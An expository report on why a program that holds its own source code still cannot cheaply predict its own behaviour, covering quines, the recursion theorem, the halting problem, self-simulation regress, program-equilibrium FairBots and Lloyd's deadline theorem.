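# Why knowing one's own source code does not make self-prediction cheap

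## What a program has when it has its own source code

Self-prediction is a program's forecast of its own future output, or of some property of that output. The subject belongs to computability theory, which Alan Turing and others founded in the 1930s to find out which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. It also interests people who study decision makers that have to reason about themselves. A program can hold a complete copy of its own source code, meaning the full text of its instructions, and still have no quick way to find out what it will do. An ordinary program always gives the same output for the same input, so its source code and input together determine the result, but working out that result can still take a lot of computation.

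### Programs, machines and steps

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out mechanically. The Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936, is the standard way to make "mechanically" exact. It has a tape of squares, each holding one symbol, a head that sits on one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states, which serve as a very small memory. Its program is a table that gives a symbol to write, a direction to move in and the next internal state for each combination of internal state and symbol under the head.

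The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes an example of a machine that adds two whole numbers. On its tape, a row of n + 1 ones represents the number n (so a single 1 represents zero), and a 0 separates the two numbers. The machine starts in state 1 with its head on the leftmost 1.

| Internal state | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no rule | write 0, go right, state 2 |
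| 2 | write 1, go right, state 3 | keep 1, go right, state 2 |
| 3 | keep 0, go right, state 4 | keep 1, go left, state 3 |
| 4 | no rule | write 0, go right, stop |

State 1 erases the first 1. State 2 moves right to the 0 between the two numbers and replaces it with a 1. State 3 goes back to the left end, and state 4 erases one more 1 and stops. For 3 + 4, the tape starts with four 1s, a 0 and five 1s. Twelve steps later it holds eight 1s, which stand for 7.

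A step is one application of one rule. The work a computation takes is usually measured in steps, because their number doesn't depend on the speed of the hardware. Under Turing's definition, a function is computable if some machine eventually produces the answer, no matter how many steps that takes. The Stanford entry notes that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

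An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, such as the software that runs Python code. Turing designed one on paper, the universal machine. One region of its tape holds the rule table of another machine, and the other holds a running record of that machine's tape, head position and internal state. The universal machine finds the rule that fits the latest entry in the record, writes the next entry, and repeats. Simulating a program means finding out what it does by carrying out its steps one after another like this. Simulation reproduces any run faithfully, but it is slow, because the universal machine compares and copies symbols one at a time and so takes many steps for each step of the other machine.

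### How a program gets its own text

A program can have its own full text, though it isn't obvious how. Michael Sipser begins his MIT lecture *Recursion Theorem and Logic* by explaining the difficulty. A program can print "Hello, world" by storing those words. To print itself the same way, it would have to store its whole text, but it also needs instructions for printing, so it is always longer than what it stores. The stored copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

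The way out is to store a template and rebuild the rest. Here is a complete Python program that prints itself:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The program is 41 characters long and the string between the quotation marks is only 21, so the string cannot contain a full copy of the program. Instead, it has a placeholder, `%r`, where the string itself belongs. The last instruction replaces the placeholder with the string in quotation marks, turns the doubled `%%` into a single `%`, and prints the result. The output is the line above, character for character. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

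Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, match the parts of a quine to those of a self-copying machine that John von Neumann designed in the late 1940s. The machine follows its blueprint once to build a new machine and copies it once, without interpreting it, to give the new machine a blueprint of its own. A quine likewise uses its stored string once as a pattern to follow and once as text to copy.

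In 1938, Stephen Kleene proved a result much more general than the existence of programs that print themselves. For any program T that takes a program's text and some further data as inputs, his second recursion theorem guarantees a program R that takes only the data and does exactly what T would do with that data and R's own text. A programmer can therefore put the line "obtain my own text" into any program, and a mechanical procedure will turn the line into ordinary instructions. The University of Waterloo's course notes *Recursion Theorem* state that "Every Turing machine can obtain its own description". This ability does not expand what machines can compute because, as MIT OpenCourseWare's slides *Self-Reference and the Recursion Theorem* explain, each self-referring program has an ordinary equivalent.

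A program that has its own source code can do anything with it that a program can do with text, such as measure its length or pass it to an interpreter. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that simulates its own source code for up to a fixed number of steps T. Without this limit, the simulation might never end, and the version of the theorem they use applies only to procedures that always finish.

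### Code, state and behaviour

All of this concerns the text. Two other things are easy to mistake for it.

A program's source code is different from its state and its behaviour. Its full state at a given moment, which Turing called the complete configuration, is everything on the tape, the position of the head and the internal state. The adding machine's code is the table above, which doesn't change when the machine runs, but its state changes with every step. Five steps into 3 + 4, the tape holds nine 1s in a row, the head is on the fifth of them and the internal state is 3. A program's behaviour is what it outputs when it runs and whether it stops. The adding machine adds any two numbers and halts. Many different codes share that behaviour, since adding a useless fifth state to the table doesn't change any answer.

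The distinction helps with a well-known argument against complete self-knowledge. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast a player who controls a video game from outside with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The second agent is smaller than its world, so it has no room for an accurate, detailed model of it. In *Embedded World-Models*, a chapter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they add that such a model would have to include every detail of the agent itself, which would make the model as big as the whole agent.

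Quines show that a program can contain a complete description of its own source code. The text is finite and fixed, and a template plus a rule for filling it in is enough to recover it. Demski and Garrabrant use quining in their example of an agent choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, where it lets the agent's program and the world's program refer to each other.

A program that contains its own source code can't always also contain a complete description of its current memory state. Suppose it has N bits of memory and needs at least one of them for something other than describing itself. The description then has at most N − 1 bits, so it can take at most $2^{N-1}$ different values, while the memory can be in $2^N$ different states. At least two states must therefore share a description. Some states compress well, such as a nearly blank memory, but no scheme can compress every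 state. Writing a snapshot also changes the memory, so the finished snapshot describes an earlier state. The program can still read any particular memory cell when it needs to.

How much does that limit self-prediction? Less than it seems, I think many readers will find, once they notice what the code already settles.

If no new input arrives during the run, a program's code and starting tape determine every later state, so a program that has both can work out its future by computation, without further observation. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent in this position, which has the true physics and initial conditions of its world but can infer the consequences only very approximately. They use the term logical uncertainty for its remaining uncertainty about what follows from information it already has.

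### The halting problem

Turing and his contemporaries showed that no program can work out, for every piece of source code, what the code will do when run. This is true even of the simple question of whether it ever stops, which is the halting problem.

Suppose a program T could take the text of any program, always finish, and correctly output "stops" or "runs forever". By the recursion theorem, we can write a program P that obtains its own text and runs T on it. P then does the opposite of T's output, looping forever if T outputs "stops" and stopping if T outputs "runs forever", so T is wrong about P. The argument assumes nothing else about T, so no program gives the right answer in every case.

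Christopher Strachey (1965) published nearly this version in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Turing had given him a proof in 1953, but Strachey had promptly forgotten the details. Turing's 1936 paper usually gets the credit, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that it contains neither the term "halting problem" nor this argument, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. He proved that a related question is undecidable, namely whether a machine will keep printing digits forever. Kleene gave the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the phrase "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because his framework supplied nearly everything the later proof uses.

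The computer scientist Scott Aaronson connects the proof to an old argument against perfect introspection: anyone who could determine what they were going to do ten seconds from now could then do something else. This argument works only if the person learns the prediction in time to act on it. Somebody who watches T output "stops" for P can conclude that P will loop, but T itself can't get P right, because P contains T and reverses its answer.

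The theorem rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it stops. Rice's theorem extends this to every question about behaviour whose answer differs between programs. Individual programs can still be predictable. The adding machine always stops, for example, and a reader can prove this from its table in a few minutes.

The proof assumes an unlimited tape, but real computers have finite memory, which makes it possible in principle to determine whether they halt. A machine with N bits of memory and no outside input has only $2^N$ possible states. If it runs for more than $2^N$ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever, so an observer that waits that long can always settle whether it stops. But the observer needs memory for a step counter as well as for the machine it is observing, so it doesn't fit inside that machine. The wait is also too long to be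 useful to a program. For a memory of 300 bits, under 40 bytes, $2^N$ is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### What makes a forecast cheap

In this report, a forecast is cheap if it takes fewer steps than running the program and finishes before the action is due. A forecast can meet one condition without the other. A program that needs a minute of computing and has to act at noon can do a full trial run in the morning, which is in time but saves no steps. A shortcut that takes half as many steps as the program will finish too late if it starts when the program is three quarters done.

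Having the source code guarantees neither condition. Obtaining the code takes about as much computation as writing it out, and the code may be tiny compared with the run. For example, another machine in the Stanford entry has four rules, two of which it never uses, and it prints 0 and 1 alternately forever.

Four ways of forecasting a program come up repeatedly in work on self-prediction: running it, deducing what it will do, forecasting coarsely, and learning from a record. The adding machine is simple enough to show all four. Suppose its first number is a million and somebody wants to forecast the run.

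Running or simulating the machine gives the exact answer but takes at least 2,000,006 steps. Deduction is much faster here. We can deduce from the table that when the first number is n, the machine takes exactly $2n + 6$ steps, whatever the second number is, because it crosses the first number once going right and once coming back, with a few extra steps at the ends. The answer then takes only one multiplication and one addition. This formula exists because the machine is very regular. Deduction is difficult mostly for programs that have no such regularity, or none that anyone has found.

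A coarse forecast gives up detail for speed. If a program adds two positive numbers and the first is at least a million, one can forecast that the sum will be at least a million without looking at the second. That forecast is correct, takes almost no computation, and is good enough for some purposes.

Learning from a record of past runs doesn't require the source code. Somebody who has seen the machine take 6, 8 and 10 steps when the first number was 0, 1 and 2 may well guess 12 steps for 3 and 2,000,006 for a million, without reading the machine's table. Both guesses are right, but three past runs don't guarantee that the pattern continues.

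## A program that runs a copy of itself

The most direct way for a program to find out what it will do is to get its own source code, which Kleene's recursion theorem always allows, and run it. This works well enough on a different input. It fails on the input the program is already working on, because the copy then has to run another copy on that input, and so on without end.

### Why the run never ends

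Suppose a program called Echo receives a question and follows three instructions. It obtains its own source code, simulates that code on the same question until the simulated copy answers, then checks the answer for spelling mistakes and outputs it. The simulated copy has the same code and the same question, so it starts a simulation too, and so does every copy after it. Each copy waits for the one it is simulating, so none of them reaches the spelling check.

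If a copy ever returned an answer, Echo could return the same answer without contradiction. But each copy must wait for another copy to finish, so none ever returns one.

The same conclusion follows from counting steps. Suppose that Echo did stop, after T steps. The simulated copy would also need T steps, because it has the same text and input. Each simulated step costs c steps on the real machine, where c is the overhead and is at least 1. Fetching the text and checking the spelling take some further number of steps, w. So

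$$T \ge cT + w.$$

Since c is at least 1, cT is at least as large as T, and w is greater than zero, so no finite T satisfies this. Faster hardware doesn't help, because it speeds up both sides equally. A simulator with no overhead (c = 1) doesn't help either.

The inequality rules out only a complete step-by-step simulation. If Echo had a shortcut that took S steps, the requirement would be T ≥ S + w, which holds when S is small enough. For example, if the last line of a program cuts every answer to 80 characters, the program can report at the start that its answer will have at most 80 characters. The time hierarchy theorem sets one limit on such shortcuts.

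Overhead also makes a nested run slow, even if it stops. Suppose each program does w = 1,000 steps of its own work and takes c = 10 steps to simulate one step of its copy, and the innermost copy answers in 1,000 steps without simulating anything. A program with one copy below it takes 10 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 steps. With two copies below it, it takes 10 × 11,000 + 1,000 = 111,000.

| Copies below the top program | Steps in all | Time at a billion steps per second |
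|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 11 microseconds |
| 2 | 111,000 | 111 microseconds |
| 3 | 1,111,000 | 1.1 milliseconds |
| 9 | about 1.1 trillion | about 19 minutes |
| 12 | about 1.1 quadrillion | about 13 days |

A step at depth k passes through k interpreters, so it takes $c^k$ real steps. With c = 1, the total would grow only in proportion to the depth, to 4,000 steps with three copies. This is the case when a Python function calls itself, because the inner call runs at full speed. When an interpreter runs another interpreter, each level multiplies the number of steps by c again.

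### Self-runs that stop

Many programs run a copy of themselves and still finish. They do this by changing something about the inner run, and the change always leaves the forecast incomplete.

In ordinary recursion, the input gets smaller with each call. A program can compute the factorial of 10 by running itself on 9 and multiplying the result by 10, and the chain ends at 1. The inequality no longer applies, since it now relates the time for 10 to the time for 9. But the copy returns 362,880, which is the program's output for 9, and the program still has to compute its output for 10.

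A step limit, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' self-simulating program, guarantees that the run ends. But when a program simulates its own present run, the simulation always reaches the limit before it finishes. Suppose Echo simulates itself for at most L steps. If the copy finished within the limit, the simulation would be complete, and the impossible inequality would hold again. So the copy never finishes, and the only result the simulation supports is "don't know". With L = 10,000 and the numbers above, Echo's run takes 101,000 steps, and the simulation covers only the first 10,000. Raising L doesn't help, because it also makes the run longer.

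In one variant, each program gets a limited number of steps, called "gas", and can pass part of it on to the programs it simulates. A commenter suggested this on *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post about programs that read each other's code. The innermost copy runs out of gas and returns a default answer, so the levels above it can finish. But the copies no longer have the same input, because each has less gas than its caller. If the default is "no", the program may predict "no" only because a copy far down ran out of gas.

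Another way out is to run a copy that lacks the forecasting step. For example, suppose a program orders 100 units whenever a warehouse has fewer than 20 left. Its owner adds a step that forecasts the order and, if it exceeds the free space, cuts it to fit. When there is space for 60 units, the copy without this step predicts an order of 100, but the full program orders 60. The forecast is wrong on exactly the days when the added step changes the order.

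Somebody could also run a replica on a second machine, with the same source code and input. If the replica starts earlier or runs faster, it gives a complete and exact forecast in time. This requires a second full run, and only the person watching the replica has the forecast. If that person feeds the result back to the original, the original has an input that the replica lacked, and correcting for this requires a replica of the replica.

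Finally, a program can decide early and store the decision. For example, it might work out in the morning that it will accept any price above 50. At noon, it can predict its own behaviour with one memory lookup, and the prediction is right as long as it carries out the stored decision. However, it still had to do the computation in the morning, and it has to disregard anything it has received since. If it reopens the question at noon, the stored decision may not match what it then does.

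### Popper's calculating machine

The philosopher Karl Popper argued against complete self-prediction in a 1950 article, "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics". He disputed Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that an intelligence with exact information about the present state of the world could calculate the whole future. Popper replaced this intelligence with a calculating machine. The machine is a physical part of the world, so a complete forecast of the world has to include a forecast of the machine.

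The argument, in outline, is that a machine needs a full description of its current state to predict its state at noon. Like any snapshot a program takes of its own memory, the finished description fits an earlier state, and updating it changes the state again. The prediction has the same problem, because the machine's state at noon includes the memory that holds the prediction, so a full prediction would have to contain itself. A machine that keeps correcting its prediction finishes only once the event has happened.

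Only this part of Popper's argument is a regress. According to Takács, Popper also derived the impossibility of self-prediction from the work of Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. That argument resembles the proof that the halting problem is undecidable and involves no endless nesting. Another problem is that receiving a prediction can change what the receiver does. Michael Scriven and Donald MacKay discussed this in the 1960s, in the context of free will. The problem disappears if the prediction is a fixed point, meaning that it stays correct once its own effect is taken into account.

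The regress of descriptions doesn't arise for a program that can rebuild its own text and has kept its starting input, because it never needs a snapshot of its memory. Popper's machine runs into the regress because it starts from its current state, which keeps changing.

The regress of running remains even when a program, like Echo, has a complete description of itself. The inequality for Echo uses only the text and the input, so a machine that has both still can't simulate its present run to the end. Popper's machine has a different problem, because it can't finish writing the description.

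Popper's conclusion also concerns all of a machine's future states, and some single states are easy to predict. A program can write "in one second this memory will be blank" and then erase everything, including that sentence. Those few words correctly predict the program's entire state at that moment.

What this implies about determinism depends on how determinism is defined. Rummens and Cuypers use "embedded predictability" for a universe in which some part can predict all the universe's future events, and distinguish it from predictability from outside. They note that Popper similarly separated the metaphysical thesis of determinism from scientific predictability. Takács concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself, which is defensible if "scientific determinism" means prediction from inside. But the future need not be open. Each step of Echo's run follows from the previous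 one by a fixed rule, and anyone who reads its three instructions can see that it will run forever. John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's later book *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, counted the point about calculators among Popper's reasonable arguments against Laplace.

### Two programs that run each other

The regress also appears when two programs predict each other. If each predicts by running the other, the first program's run contains a run of the second, which contains a run of the first, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for learning agents that model one another, and consistent mutual prediction is a main aim of its theory.

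Game theorists study the simplest version of this problem in program games, where each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other player does, so in the ordinary game both defect.

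Access to source code changes that. Early papers proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3, and neither gains by switching to another program. But an extra space in one of the texts makes both programs defect.

A more natural idea is for a program to run its opponent and copy the opponent's choice. Only the opponent's behaviour then matters, not the spacing or wording of its code. But two such programs run each other forever, as Caspar Oesterheld explains in a podcast interview (Filan 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) proposes a small fix, which later papers call the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε (epsilon), the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program,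 with itself as the other player, and copies the opponent's choice.

In one game between two copies, A and B, with ε = 0.05, each program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates immediately if the number is below 0.05.

- A draws 0.62, so it runs B's program.
- The simulated B draws 0.31, so it runs A's program.
- The simulated A draws 0.03, so it cooperates.
- The simulated B copies that and cooperates, and then A does the same.

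The real B runs its own chain, with its own random numbers. Each chain can end only in cooperation, which every level above it copies, so both players cooperate and get 3 points each.

The inner run uses new random numbers, so this doesn't violate the inequality, which rules out a program that runs itself on its present input and stops. If every copy started its random number generator from the same seed, a first draw of 0.62 at the top would mean a first draw of 0.62 at every level, and the chain would never end. Because the draws are new, the program gets only a sample of what its opponent does against it, and the opponent's actual run may turn out differently. That possibility doesn't matter between two FairBots, because every sample is "cooperate". Against a program that defects 30 percent of the time, a single simulation can easily show cooperation when the real opponent is about to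 defect.

The sample is still good enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose one player replaces the FairBot with a program that defects with probability q. This adds q points to that player's score on average. The remaining FairBot samples a defection, and so defects in return, with probability (1 − ε)q, which lowers the deviating player's average score by 3(1 − ε)q points. The deviation gains nothing as long as 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, so ε can be as high as 2/3, the bound Oesterheld gives. At ε = 0.05, a player who always defects gets 1.15 points on average.

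The FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could safely take 4 points by defecting. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, finds this sad. Oesterheld is less sure, partly because the opponent's author may be choosing at random between several programs, some of which check how others treat the unconditional cooperator.

### What the levels cost

Let E be the expected number of levels in a chain, counting the top program. The top program is always one level, and with probability 1 − ε another chain of the same kind follows, so E = 1 + (1 − ε)E. This gives E = 1/ε, or 20 levels for ε = 0.05. Nineteen of those are simulations, which matches Filan's figure of (1 − ε)/ε in the interview. About half of all chains end within 14 levels, but about one in 170 has more than 100.

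Filan considers this wasteful, since a smaller ε adds levels that produce nothing new. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a clever compiler could skip most of the work. It would recognise from the two programs' source code that they will call each other until the ε clause takes effect, draw the depth of the chain directly from the right distribution, and apply the copying rule that many times. For two FairBots, the compiler could deduce that every chain ends in cooperation and output "cooperate" without simulating anything. Such deduction works only for opponents whose code the compiler can recognise.

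These figures count levels. To get steps, we need the overhead again. The program at depth k runs with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, and its w steps cost $c^k w$ steps on the real machine. The expected total is therefore

$$w\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\big((1-\varepsilon)c\big)^k = \frac{w}{1-(1-\varepsilon)c},$$

and this is finite only if c is below 1/(1 − ε), which is about 1.053 for ε = 0.05. With w = 1,000 and no overhead, a chain costs 20,000 steps on average. An overhead of 2 percent raises this to about 32,000, and 5 percent raises it to 400,000. At 5.3 percent the average is infinite, even though every chain still ends with probability 1. The rare long chains are then so expensive that they outweigh their rarity.

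With c = 10, an ordinary chain of 14 levels takes about 11 quadrillion steps, or four months at a billion steps per second. To make the average finite, ε would have to be above 0.9, but then the FairBot cooperates so freely that other programs do better by defecting against it. Cooperation is stable only for ε up to 2/3, and keeping the average finite in that range requires c to be below 3. So the method needs a way to run the other program at close to full speed.

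The literature mostly sets this aside. Oesterheld and Filan count rounds in the interview. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the main later paper on simulation in program games, counts simulations and treats comparing a random number with ε as instant. That amounts to setting c = 1, which fairly describes a program that calls its opponent as an ordinary function.

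A time limit would cap the computation, but it brings back the "don't know" result. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. If BudgetBot plays an ε-grounded FairBot on a machine that gets through 50 levels of simulation in a second, only the 25 FairBot levels can end the chain, because BudgetBot has no ε clause. With ε = 0.05, about 28 percent of chains will run past the time limit. In those games BudgetBot defects against a program that would have cooperated.

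### More than one opponent

With two opponents to predict, the chain of simulations becomes a tree. A FairBot that simulates both makes 2(1 − ε) calls on average, which is 1.9 for ε = 0.05, and each of those calls leads to about 1.9 more. The tree stops if the program cooperates at once or if both simulations stop, so the probability f that it stops satisfies f = ε + (1 − ε)f². Cooper and colleagues show that f is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 5.3 percent here, so about 19 runs in 20 never stop. More generally, the probability of stopping is below 1 whenever a program makes more than one simulation on average.

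Sometimes a single simulation is enough. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each program can pick one opponent at random, run it and copy its choice. Cooper and colleagues show that cooperation is then stable for ε up to 1/3. One simulation is not enough in games where players have to punish whoever defected first, because a program can't tell from it whether a simulated defection was itself a punishment for an earlier defection further down the chain of simulations.

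The solution treats the random numbers as part of the input. Each program receives a long random sequence and counts the entries before the first one below ε. For the sequence 0.62, 0.31, 0.03 the count is 2. A program with a count of zero chooses immediately. Any other program simulates all the players, including itself, on the same sequence with one or more entries removed from the front. In the example, the simulated programs have counts of 1 or 0. This is ordinary recursion on a shrinking input, so it always ends.

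The number of simulations still grows exponentially with the count. In a three-player game, a program with a count of 19 sets off $4^{19}$ runs, about 275 billion, if each simulation starts from scratch. Nearly all of these runs are duplicates. Only three different simulations exist for each smaller count, so 57 are enough if the program stores and reuses each result. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without storage, the expected running time is infinite if at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2. Storing the results makes it finite, and it then grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

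The method works best when all the programs receive the same random sequence, because a simulation then shows what the other programs do on their actual numbers. If each program has a private sequence, a simulation shows only what the others would do on different numbers. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this problem with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others nothing, unless both of them hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9.

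The threat of lawyers keeps all three pirates cooperating when their programs share a random sequence. If each program has a private sequence instead, a pirate can submit one that defects three quarters of the time, depending on a random number far along its sequence. Each of the other two programs finds a defection in its simulations with probability 3/4, independently of what the other finds and of what the defector actually does. Often only one of them hires a lawyer, which achieves nothing. The defector averages at least 10 21/32 pieces, so full cooperation is not stable.

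## A decision maker that must answer before a deadline

Echo runs forever because nothing stops it. Real decisions usually have a deadline, which at least guarantees that the run ends. Seth Lloyd (2012), in *A Turing test for free will*, asked whether a decision maker with a deadline can find out what it will decide faster than by making the decision. Lloyd wanted to explain why people feel free even if physics fixes everything they do, and he proposed that nobody can know their decision until they have worked through it. His theorem supports this only in part, and the slogan he draws from it claims more than the theorem proves.

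### Silence counts as no

A decision maker is any system that takes in a question and outputs a choice. Lloyd treats each one as a Turing machine that answers yes or no. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate any physical system, so his results also cover a dog choosing between fighting and fleeing. Programs and questions are both strings of bits, so one decision maker's program can serve as a question for another, or for itself.

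Without a deadline, some decision makers never answer, and the halting proof shows that no program can forecast every decision maker. Lloyd concedes that this may not matter in practice, because the proof allows unlimited time and memory. He therefore gives decision maker d a limit of T(|d| + |k|) steps to answer question k, where |d| and |k| are the lengths of d and k in bits and T is a function that grows with the length. If d hasn't answered by then, that counts as no, just as the dog must fight if she hasn't decided to flee by a certain moment.

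Every question now has a definite answer, which a program can always find by simulating d, counting the steps, and outputting "no" if the limit passes without an answer. But this simulation takes more steps than d does. Lloyd proves that no method can always finish within the limit for every decision maker, even by looking for shortcuts in the source code.

### The proof

The proof adapts a diagonal argument that Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, used to sort problems by the time they require. It starts from an endless table with a row for each decision maker and a column for each question. The entry in row d and column k is d's answer to question k within the limit. The corner of the table might look like this:

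| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision maker 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Decision maker 2 | no | **no** | yes | no |
| Decision maker 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decision maker 4 | no | yes | no | **no** (silence) |

1. Suppose that a method M gives every entry of the table correctly and always finishes within the limit.
2. Build a new decision maker, G. On question k, G uses M to find out what decision maker k answers to question k, and then gives the opposite answer. The diagonal of the corner above is yes, no, yes, no, so G answers no, yes, no, yes.
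3. G is a program that finishes within the limit, so it has a row in the table. That can't be row 1, because G and decision maker 1 differ on question 1. It can't be row 2, because G and decision maker 2 differ on question 2, and the same goes for every other row.
4. The contradiction is easiest to see when G receives its own number as the question. If M forecasts "yes" for G, then G answers "no", and if M forecasts "no", G answers "yes". Either way M is wrong about G, although step 1 assumed that M is always right.

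So there is no such M. Lloyd passes quickly over one detail in step 3. G does slightly more work than M, since it has to copy k and reverse the answer. If M used the whole limit, G would exceed it, and its failure to answer in time would count as no. Hartmanis and Stearns prove that a machine can be rebuilt to do two of its old steps in one new step, by packing two tape symbols into one. Speeding up M this way leaves G half of its limit for the extra work. If G's text is so short that this is still too little, one can add useless rules to it, which lengthen the text and so raise the limit without changing any answer.

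Suppose M is plain simulation, which is always right but slow, and G is run on its own number. G starts M, but M is still running when the time limit arrives, and G's failure to answer counts as "no". If M keeps running past the limit, it eventually returns "no", which is correct. M avoids the contradiction only because it takes longer than the limit allows.

Every method that forecasts all decision makers correctly will sometimes take longer than the decision maker it is forecasting. Storing the answers for these cases in a list doesn't help, because there are infinitely many of them. Each useless rule added to G produces another decision maker with the same behaviour but a different number.

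The result weakens only a little if mistakes are allowed. Lloyd reports that in the version without a deadline, every forecasting algorithm must fail on some fraction of cases, although better algorithms can reduce that fraction.

### One program or all of them

The theorem is about methods that can forecast every decision maker. It doesn't determine how hard a particular one is to forecast, and some are very easy. Consider a program that idles for a billion steps and then prints "yes". At a billion steps per second it takes a second to answer, but anyone who reads its two instructions can forecast the answer immediately. If its author adds a first line that prints "I am going to answer yes", the program also forecasts its own answer in a few steps, and the forecast is always right.

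Yet Lloyd ends his technical argument with the sentence "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." This is true of step-by-step simulation, as the case of Echo showed. But Lloyd wants to draw a conclusion about knowing one's decision in advance by any means, and the idling program is a counterexample to that. He also writes that whoever wants to predict our decisions must, on average, do at least as much computation as we do. The proof does not support "on average", because a diagonal argument shows that exceptions exist but does not show how common they are.

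The "Turing test" of Lloyd's title has the same weakness. It consists of four questions that a decision maker asks itself: whether it makes decisions, whether it does so by reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether it can at least partly simulate itself and others, and whether it can predict its own decisions. Anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe they have free will, and Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. His claim about lying holds only if the fourth question means *all* of one's decisions, because most people can honestly predict some of theirs.

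The idling program may well be unusual, but nobody has proved it. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, accept that some machines have obvious inefficiencies that a simulator can skip, but they expect such machines to be rare exceptions. They conjecture that for most machines, a universal machine can reproduce the output only through some form of step-by-step simulation. They could not settle the conjecture, and they devote much of the paper to trying to define "most" and "step-by-step" so that the conjecture is neither trivial nor false.

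In one sense, a single yes-or-no decision is always easy to forecast, because either the program that just prints "yes" or the program that just prints "no" will be correct, and both are as fast as a program can be. The difficulty is knowing which one to use. A theorem about how much computation forecasting takes therefore has to cover infinitely many questions, because a program could answer any finite set of them from a stored list.

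### How much slower a general method has to be

Hartmanis and Stearns proved more broadly that machines can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time, a result now known as the time hierarchy theorem. Forecasting every decision maker with time limit T is one problem that takes more time than T. How much more depends on how fast one fixed machine can simulate all the others.

The simulation in Hartmanis and Stearns's 1965 paper takes about T² steps to reproduce T steps of another machine. The simulated machine can have any number of tapes, but the simulator has a fixed number, so it stores all of the simulated machine's tapes on one of its own. After each simulated step, it sweeps across everything written so far to move the symbols into place. Simulating a million steps may therefore take a million sweeps, and because the written part can grow with every step, many of those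 sweeps may cover millions of squares.

A year later, Hennie and Stearns, in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, reduced this to about T log T. Their simulator keeps the symbols it needs next in a "home" column and stores the rest on either side, in areas that double in size with distance. Most simulated steps move only a few symbols near home. Rearranging a distant area takes many steps but is rarely necessary, so each area adds roughly the same amount of work per simulated step on average. The number of areas in use is about the base-2 logarithm of T, which is about 20 when T is 1,000,000.

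| Way of finding out a decision that takes 1,000,000 steps | Steps, leaving out constant factors | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Run the decision maker itself | 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| Simulate it by Hennie and Stearns's method | 20 million | 20 milliseconds |
| Simulate it by Hartmanis and Stearns's method | 1 trillion | about 17 minutes |

Lloyd cites only the T² bound, which makes forecasting look far slower than it has to be. The packing trick shows that no constant factor is enough on a Turing machine. If a general method always finished within 1,000 × T steps, it could be rebuilt to finish within T, which would contradict the theorem. So the number of steps a general method needs is above every fixed multiple of T and at most about T log T.

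These bounds describe how running time grows as inputs get longer, so the 20 in the table is only a rough guide for a real machine. The gap also depends on the kind of machine. In models that can reach any memory cell in one step, as ordinary computers nearly can, a constant factor of extra time is enough to solve new problems.

Even a small difference in running time matters to a decision maker that has to meet a deadline. If a program starts predicting its own decision when it starts deciding, and predicting takes 1 percent longer than deciding, the prediction arrives after the decision.

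### Using the forecast as the decision

One can argue that Lloyd's slogan is right, at least for sensible decision makers. Suppose they could forecast their own decision exactly with little computation. They could then skip their usual deliberation and do whatever the forecast indicates. The forecast would become their way of deciding, so deciding would take no more computation than forecasting. For the idling program, this means deleting the idle loop. Lloyd jokes about the same possibility when he imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain faster than the brain runs. The person could let the simulation make all their decisions, he writes, "leaving you with time for more enjoyable pursuits".

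By this argument, a procedure is wasteful if its output can be forecast exactly in fewer steps than the procedure takes. Such forecasts are still possible, because many procedures are wasteful and their owners may not have changed them. But if a program replaces a billion-step deliberation with a thousand-step shortcut, an exact forecast of the new program must take fewer than a thousand steps to save any computation.

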